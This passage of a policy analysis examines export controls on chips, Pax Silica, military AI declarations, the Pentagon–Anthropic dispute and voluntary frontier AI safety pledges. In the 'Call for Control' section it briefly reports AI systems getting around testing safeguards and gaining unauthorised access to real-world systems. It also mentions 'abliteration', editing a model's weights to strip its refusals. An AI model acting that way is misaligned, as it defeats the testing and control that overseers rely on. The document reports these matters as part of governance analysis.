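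Quantity matters too, since an AI company needs many thousands of chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US technology policy official, estimated in December 2025 that the AI chips Huawei made that year would together provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to about 2% by 2027. Huawei had also relied on chips that TSMC made for another company without knowing that Huawei would get them. TSMC stopped those deliveries in October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei product.

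The strongest objection is that most of this effect probably came from the ban on EUV, which resulted from a Dutch licensing decision in 2019, before the three governments reached their understanding. The later controls on immersion machines and on etching and deposition tools made it harder for SMIC to work around the lack of EUV, but nobody has measured how much they added.

Companies have also evaded the controls. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle American charges that it had sent equipment to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary without licences. It made the shipments in 2021 and 2022, when SMIC was already on the Entity List. One advantage of controlling equipment is that it is harder to smuggle than finished AI chips. Smugglers have moved chips in much larger numbers, partly because chips are easier to hide and chipmaking machines need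 the manufacturer's engineers to install them.

The United States has also loosened its own policy on chips. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. An ally that has accepted losses on equipment could fairly compare this with the exceptions Washington sought from CoCom in the 1970s.

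### The case that they sped up substitution

Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign machines, which were better and came with experienced engineers. Domestic toolmakers therefore had few demanding customers to learn from. The controls gave chipmakers a good reason to test Chinese equipment, because they might lose their American suppliers. Revenue at Naura, the largest Chinese equipment maker, grew from 9.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 29.8 billion in 2024. One industry estimate put the domestic share of equipment in Chinese factories at about 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies.

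Reuters also reported that month that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before 2022, however. It set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets in 2015. The controls also gave private companies a reason to cooperate. In 2019, a manager at a Chinese chip factory could ignore the targets and buy the better American machine, but by 2023 doing so had become a serious business risk.

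So far the evidence supports the first case for the most advanced chips and the second for most other equipment. Chinese companies have gained ground fastest in cleaning, etching and deposition, where they already had products, and slowest in lithography. If the Shenzhen project succeeds by 2030, the controls will have held China back in EUV for about a decade, counting from the Dutch decision, and the three countries will probably have lost much of their largest market for older machines.

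### China's counter-controls

Unlike the outsiders in Nordhaus's model, China retaliated, using chokepoints of its own. It produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chip equipment.

The timing of China's export controls leaves little doubt that they were retaliatory. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its equipment rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. On 3 December 2024, a day after the large update to American controls, it banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers abroad had to halt production within weeks.

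In October 2025 China went much further and claimed authority over goods made abroad that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, closely copying the American rules on foreign-made products. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China had used its minerals to get the United States to suspend a tightening of its export controls, something the Soviet Union never managed against CoCom.

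China also controls exports of software and know-how. In 2020 it added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its restricted list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public.

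### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department combined several of these efforts in an initiative called Pax Silica, which covers minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is worded generally. Signatories agree that a reliable supply chain is "indispensable to our mutual economic security" and that trustworthy AI systems matter to their security and prosperity.

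Seven countries signed at the launch, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's Spanish analysis, *Pax Silica*, also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates in the original group, and lists Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as guests. The Netherlands, which has the most important chokepoint, therefore took part from the start but held off signing until June 2026, when it signed together with Argentina and Germany (IANS, 2026, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU the same day.

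Qatar had joined on 12 January as the eighth country, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The UAE and India joined soon afterwards. By August ITIF counted 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity that favours growth over restriction.

CoCom's members had a common enemy, and most were democracies. Pax Silica includes Qatar and the UAE, monarchies that do not allow political parties, and the UAE has used spyware against its own activists. The members share an interest in American technology and in depending less on China, so they are like-minded only in their interests. Including the two Gulf states brings the coalition money, energy and ports but weakens its claim to speak for democratic values.

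Pax Silica members do not yet get much that outsiders lack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts Pax Silica with the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to ration advanced AI chips by country, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Pax Silica instead aims to give trusted partners access to American AI technology at every level, and so far it has no licensing requirements. Access does not seem to depend on joining, since the United States approved sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, a month before the launch.

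American officials have considered making membership exclusive. In August 2026 a draft letter warned signatories of Pax Silica and of the AI opportunity statement that they could not also join China's rival AI framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). Countries that deal with both sides would then have to choose. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the UAE has increasingly worked with China on its AI capacity. But the United States has not yet tied many benefits to membership that such a country would miss.

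### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The US State Department said the text turned shared principles into a partnership "with a common baseline and a path to act on it". Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the department's account in detail.

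The signatories agree to protect two kinds of assets. One is sensitive technology, including materials, components and know-how, if its theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They call for stronger enforcement of each country's existing policies on both. They also propose five working groups:

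- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of advanced AI across the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure ports and industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of the technology

The declaration creates no legal obligation and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Unlike a CoCom list, its definition of sensitive technology does not commit a government to refuse any particular sale. Two signatories, the United States and Japan, already control chipmaking equipment under national law, and those controls would continue without the declaration. The declaration could still matter if, for example, a working group got Singapore and the UAE to check where shipments of AI chips end up, since smugglers route goods through third countries. By signing, the UAE has at least publicly committed to combating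 unauthorised transfers, which Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes as the initiative's aim.

The Netherlands was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco declaration on the day. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026) that the Netherlands was expected to sign the same week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. The ten were fewer than half of the 25 governments that had joined Pax Silica by August.

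Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project would use AI and cryptographic records to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated total funding of $0. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that in the Philippines, where the initiative plans a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, tens of thousands of people were protesting against it around the time of the signing.

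### Beijing's reply

The signatories did not name China, but the Chinese government took the declaration as aimed at it. At a press conference on 16 November, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between the Chinese and American presidents. According to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), from the Chinese news site 界面, Mao answered that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. The ministry had reason to keep its tone mild, because Mao was promoting a summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents in Shenzhen at the same press conference, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026).

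State media responded more sharply. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and lose their companies customers. ASML's accounts give that prediction some support, but the losses come from the equipment controls, and the declaration has not yet stopped any sales. China also reacted more strongly to the controls. It restricted gallium and germanium exports within three days of the Dutch rules in 2023, while Mao's answer to the declaration included no countermeasure.

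## The Political Declaration on military AI and the REAIM summits

The United States justified its chip controls partly by the danger that China's armed forces would benefit from advanced AI. In February 2023 it also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which proposed standards for how armed forces, including its own, should use AI. The launch took place in The Hague at the first of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea had started. The Declaration and the summits have attracted many of the same governments, and neither creates legal obligations.

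### What the Declaration asks of armed forces

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the declaration's ten measures one by one. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration.

The measures apply to every military use of AI, including weapons and software for payroll and promotions. Endorsers agree to take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems. They should define what each system is for, test it for that purpose throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to shut it down if it behaves unexpectedly. They should also keep documentation that their own defence staff can audit, but need not show it to outsiders.

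The Declaration's measures do not ban any type of weapon or require a human to approve each attack. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing them, but the Declaration sets no format or deadline.

American officials drew much of the text from rules they already had. The measure on unintended bias comes from the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI and closely resembles a NATO principle. Steene and Jenks cite the reviews required by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as an example of senior oversight. Most autonomous weapons must undergo these reviews before they enter development and again before troops receive them. The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon updated it three weeks before the United States launched the Declaration. The United States therefore had to change little or nothing to comply.

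The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Few governments endorsed it, and some objected that the clause seemed to legitimise nuclear weapons, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook. The United States gained more endorsers by dropping the clause, one of the most specific commitments in the text, and relaunching the Declaration that November.

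### Endorsers and working groups

By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Less than two weeks later, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 had done so, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China. The total reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 by the end of that year.

Endorsers held their first meeting in Washington in March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 161 participants from 60 countries, so at least six countries that had not endorsed the Declaration also attended. The endorsers set up three working groups, one on testing and safeguards, one on training and documentation, and one on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States chaired the groups.

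The groups were supposed to help governments put the measures into practice by sharing methods and developing technical standards, but they are not known to have published any standards. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in October 2024 the Pentagon's deputy secretary still listed the number of endorsers among its AI office's achievements, although endorsements don't show that governments have put the measures into practice.

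The Trump administration formally left the Freedom Online Coalition, but it is not known to have withdrawn from the Declaration or called another meeting of the endorsers. The most recent known count of endorsers is from December 2024. The administration's conduct in early 2026, at the third REAIM summit and in its dealings with an American AI company, suggests it has little interest in reviving the effort.

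### Three summits, three texts

REAIM invites companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, and each summit has ended with a text that governments can choose to endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, compares the three summits.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
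| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Roughly 70% of the approximately 90 governments represented in Seoul backed the Blueprint. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present (41%) had signed by the close, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 states, or 53% of the number that attended. The Hague summit is harder to compare because counts of its endorsers range from just over 50 to about 60.

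A falling number of signatures could be a good sign if the commitments were becoming more demanding, and there is some evidence that they are. The 2026 text aims at "operationalization" of the earlier principles (REAIM, 2026) and asks states to share information on their national oversight of military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

According to RSIS, the text also left out three of the five core recommendations that REAIM's own expert commission made in September 2025: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. It took up the other two, on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility.

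Politics explains the drop better. RSIS points to worsening relations between the United States and China and to a new quarrel between the United States and Europe, partly over Greenland. The organisers had also postponed the summit from September 2025, which reduced momentum. India and Israel had already declined to endorse the Seoul text, and the Netherlands and South Korea had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

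### Military AI rules before and after endorsement

Armed forces keep most of their use of AI secret, so published policy is the best available place to look for an effect. Britain's policy comes closest to showing one. In June 2022 its Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for military AI, including human responsibility, reliability and the reduction of bias. Britain endorsed the Declaration in November 2023. A year later the ministry published a directive, JSP 936, that turns the 2022 principles into instructions for the people who develop and run AI systems, with ethical risk assessments and named senior officers who answer for them.

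At most, the Declaration gave officials one more reason to finish work that they would probably have done anyway. The directive came after the Declaration, which asks armed forces to adopt and implement such measures, but it implements Britain's own principles, which were 17 months old when Britain endorsed the Declaration. A House of Lords committee had also pressed the government on AI in weapons in late 2023.

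The Netherlands accepted NATO's six principles for military AI in October 2021. In 2022 it joined six other European states in proposing to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control, which goes further than anything in the Declaration. No Dutch military rule is known to have resulted from endorsing the Declaration, and the government has put more visible effort into the REAIM summits and the UN.

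India did not endorse the Declaration or the Seoul Blueprint, yet in October 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, its armed forces published a framework for judging whether AI systems are trustworthy. Armed forces have practical reasons to want reliable software whether or not their governments endorse such agreements.

Among endorsers, the United States has most clearly changed its policy since 2023. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy required every contract for AI services to let the Defense Department use them for any lawful purpose.

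### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The new contract rule led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

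In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or possibly use emergency production powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

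The government mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael also wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation. He cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and the company's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

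Two federal courts have reached different results because they applied different laws. On 27 August the district court in California set aside one designation, which had been made under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism and had denied it a hearing. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

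The federal appeals court in Washington considered a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its political views. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on the use of its product, and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat.

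On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

The Declaration commits governments and gives suppliers no say, so the dispute is not evidence that the United States broke it. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms and still apply its own directive on autonomous weapons. But the Declaration's measures on well-defined uses and rigorous testing reflect much the same concern about reliability that Anthropic raised, and an "any lawful use" clause leaves it entirely to the Pentagon to act on that concern. The Declaration seems to have played no visible part in the dispute.

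American policy on hacking tools is harder to reconcile with this position. In November 2026 the United States endorsed the Pall Mall guidelines, which ask vendors to guard against misuse by customers. Seven weeks earlier, its lawyers had successfully defended excluding a vendor that insisted on its own limits.

### A step toward UN rules or a substitute for a treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons. Since 2017 a group of government experts has led the talks, deciding by consensus. In 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Critics suspect that the United States, which has opposed such a treaty, offered its voluntary Declaration to reduce pressure for one.

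American positions in the talks give the charge some support. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, record that in 2025 the United States described human control and judgment as useful guidance for obeying the laws of war, but denied that they were existing legal requirements. The Declaration fits that position because it recommends good practice without changing the law. Steene and Jenks present it as a first step toward strong international norms and say it does not prejudice talks elsewhere.

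Some governments that endorsed the Declaration have also sought a treaty or another new instrument. Austria chaired one of the Declaration's working groups while also calling for negotiations and sponsoring the UN's annual resolutions on autonomous weapons, which began in 2023. In September 2025, 42 parties to the weapons convention said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, without specifying that it should be binding. They included Austria and Portugal, both working-group chairs, as well as Finland, France and Germany. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which had also endorsed the Declaration, were not on the list. The Netherlands was also absent, perhaps because a Dutch diplomat chairs the talks.

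The convention's consensus rule allowed the United States to block a treaty by itself, without the Declaration. Russia could do the same, and it has insisted on agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons before discussing any rules. The critics may be right about American motives, but the Declaration probably made little difference to the outcome.

The case that small-group texts prepared the way for UN resolutions is stronger for REAIM than for the American Declaration. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, drafted a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Palayer and Bruun find that it carries over the spirit of the Seoul Blueprint, which 63 states had endorsed three months earlier. The Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution brought ideas from a voluntary summit to nearly every state, including many that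 had never signed a REAIM text.

The wider support came with weaker content. The resolution omitted the Blueprint's reference to weapons of mass destruction and mainly affirms that existing law applies, invites states to keep talking and asks the secretary-general to collect their views. Russia objected that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group and could fragment the talks on autonomous weapons. A second resolution in 2025 called for three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. The nuclear-armed states all voted against or abstained on a separate 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

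## Government-backed safety pledges on frontier AI

The texts on military AI cover governments' own use of the technology. Private companies build and run frontier AI, so governments that wanted safety rules but had no laws in place wrote pledges for companies to sign or follow. The US government did this first, on its own. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, had accepted eight voluntary commitments. These included testing models before release, developing ways to label AI-generated content, and protecting model weights, the numbers needed to run a trained model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

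Groups of governments have since brokered four main texts, which differ in who signs them and in whether a company can tell afterwards that it has broken its pledge.

### The Hiroshima code

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started talks on AI that became known as the Hiroshima process. On 30 October the G7 leaders published a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, throughout a model's life, and use internal and outside testers. They should also publish what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their weights and work on watermarks for AI-generated content.

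Much of this repeats the White House commitments. The G7 leaders added that nobody should develop advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values. Neither of the two 2026 texts mentions democracy.

No company signs the code, and it has no deadlines or limits on risk. A developer that tested its models a little and published a short description of them could reasonably say it was following the code.

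### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The 20 signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, three Chinese companies and two Emirati organisations.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say how the company would assess severe risks, at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would keep its models' risks below that threshold. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

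That is the most demanding promise in any of the four texts, and the deadline made part of it easy to check. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit. They did not agree on any, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even that summit's general closing statement.

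### The Call for Control

By September 2026 governments had more specific worries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. On 21 September its signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, with Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister at the top of the list. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that 21 countries had signed a day later, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

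The Call recommends that companies adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It recommends that governments coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get access to expertise. It also recommends that UN members explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

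No company signed the Call, and the leaders who signed it made no commitments of their own. Testing becomes mandatory only when a legislature requires it. Eight of the 20 states belong to the EU, which already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, so for them the Call describes existing law. The other 12 did not commit to passing such a law. The idea of an institution that convenes states at agreed thresholds goes further than the Seoul text, but the leaders only called on UN members to explore it.

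### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to do

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on a joint declaration. Governments and companies signed the same text, which had not happened with the other three. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control among the work it builds on.

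The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three commitments.

Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. It will focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and on loss of control. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

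Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will make sure they can halt any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

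Signatories commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments will offer whistleblowers secure channels.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, because a company either can or cannot stop a training run. It also covers models that the public never sees. The words "within their control" limit the promise, because several signatories publish model weights or host them for others, and a company cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. Developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they do not promise any specific response.

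The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker, since a company that lets nobody test its models could claim that its existing arrangements meet it. The governments' promise on liability is weaker still. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive, and the declaration does not commit its EU signatories to reviving the proposal.

### Who signed the Paris Call

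The published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the meeting, names six governments and ten companies. The newest official list, which the Dutch government published on 10 November, has nine of each:

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

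Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain are on the Dutch list but not the Canadian one. The Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list, which also has four civil society signatories. Both lists come with a passage on the need for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the French and Dutch versions add "verification".

According to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments, so they are not opposed to pledges in general. Most of the companies that signed do not develop frontier AI. For example, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's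 models.

Britain had stayed out of the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. In *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), 10 Downing Street's account of the meeting, the government said that AI would top the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and that it would seek to advance international AI standards.

Of the 20 states on the Finnish list in September, only five appear on the Dutch list in November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Spain, Singapore and Australia are among those missing. They may simply not have attended the meeting, and the Paris Call remains open to new signatories.

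Both coalitions include states that are not democracies. Freedom House classes Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as not free, and all four signed the Call for Control. Bahrain also signed the Paris Call. Like the members of Pax Silica, these states share an interest more than a political system. This may not matter much for testing and incident reporting, because undemocratic governments can also want warnings about dangerous models. It matters more for the pledge to protect whistleblowers. Bahrain has promised to let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation, but it is among the governments that researchers found using FinFisher spyware.

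### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories have no shared limits on risk. The French AI safety centre CeSIA has long wanted such limits. It coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Twelve Nobel laureates and 11 former heads of state signed it. In *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA describes its goal as replacing voluntary commitments with binding ones, including evaluation that does not depend on the companies' goodwill.

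The criticism is right about limits, where the Paris Call falls short of what companies had already accepted in Seoul. Each company there had to name a level of risk that it would not exceed and promise to stop at that level. The Paris signatories promise to be able to stop but do not say when they would. The declaration also has no deadline, and Nichols notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it.

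No signatory is known to have answered CeSIA directly. Macron argued for the text on the grounds that everyone present had made commitments on evaluation, alerts and responsibility, and the declaration's stated aim is to lay foundations. A fair defence would be that a common format for test results has to exist before anyone can agree on limits based on them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, seems to see a use for both approaches. His organisation LawZero is among the Canadian signatories, and in July he had joined CeSIA in a letter urging the European Commission to enforce its existing law.

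### The network of evaluation institutes

A common framework for evaluation would rely on public bodies that can test models, and several governments have set them up since 2023. Britain created the first, now called the AI Security Institute, around the time it hosted the first AI safety summit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories recognise that the network can help make test methods and results easier to compare.

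The network's published joint work is mostly about how to test AI models. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether their results would match. Small differences in method changed the results. A larger group then tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Safeguards were often less reliable in other languages than in English, as were the AI systems that graded the answers, so people had to check the grades.

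A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The participants said they were studying problems with the tests, not judging the models.

This joint testing is useful and probably an effect of the coalition, since institutes that never met would have had little reason to run identical tests and compare results. But it has not led to any joint decision about a model. The British and American institutes ran the best-known government tests of unreleased models, together examining a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They had access because the companies agreed. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, and its access still depended largely on such agreements.

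### Grading the White House commitments

The University of Toronto's G7 scores cover only governments. The most careful study of companies is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores what each of the 16 companies had publicly disclosed against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023.

The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged about 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged about 45%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

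A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing. Silence is easiest to excuse on security, because describing defences in detail helps attackers, so some of the zeros are probably too harsh. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so OpenAI's 83% may show that it kept its promises or that it was already doing most of these things. The higher average of the first seven companies may only mean that the White House began with those that had the largest safety teams.

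### Did companies publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul?

The companies' published frameworks allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Three of the 20 companies had already published one when they signed: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which did so four days before the summit. At the end of 2025, a list of such frameworks kept by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included 12 companies. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

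Compliance was therefore 60%. Three companies had published before signing. Of the other 17, nine (about 53%) published afterwards, most of them in the weeks around the February 2025 deadline. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and an Emirati company would probably not all have chosen that moment without the pledge. This is among the best evidence in the eight cases that a voluntary pledge changed behaviour.

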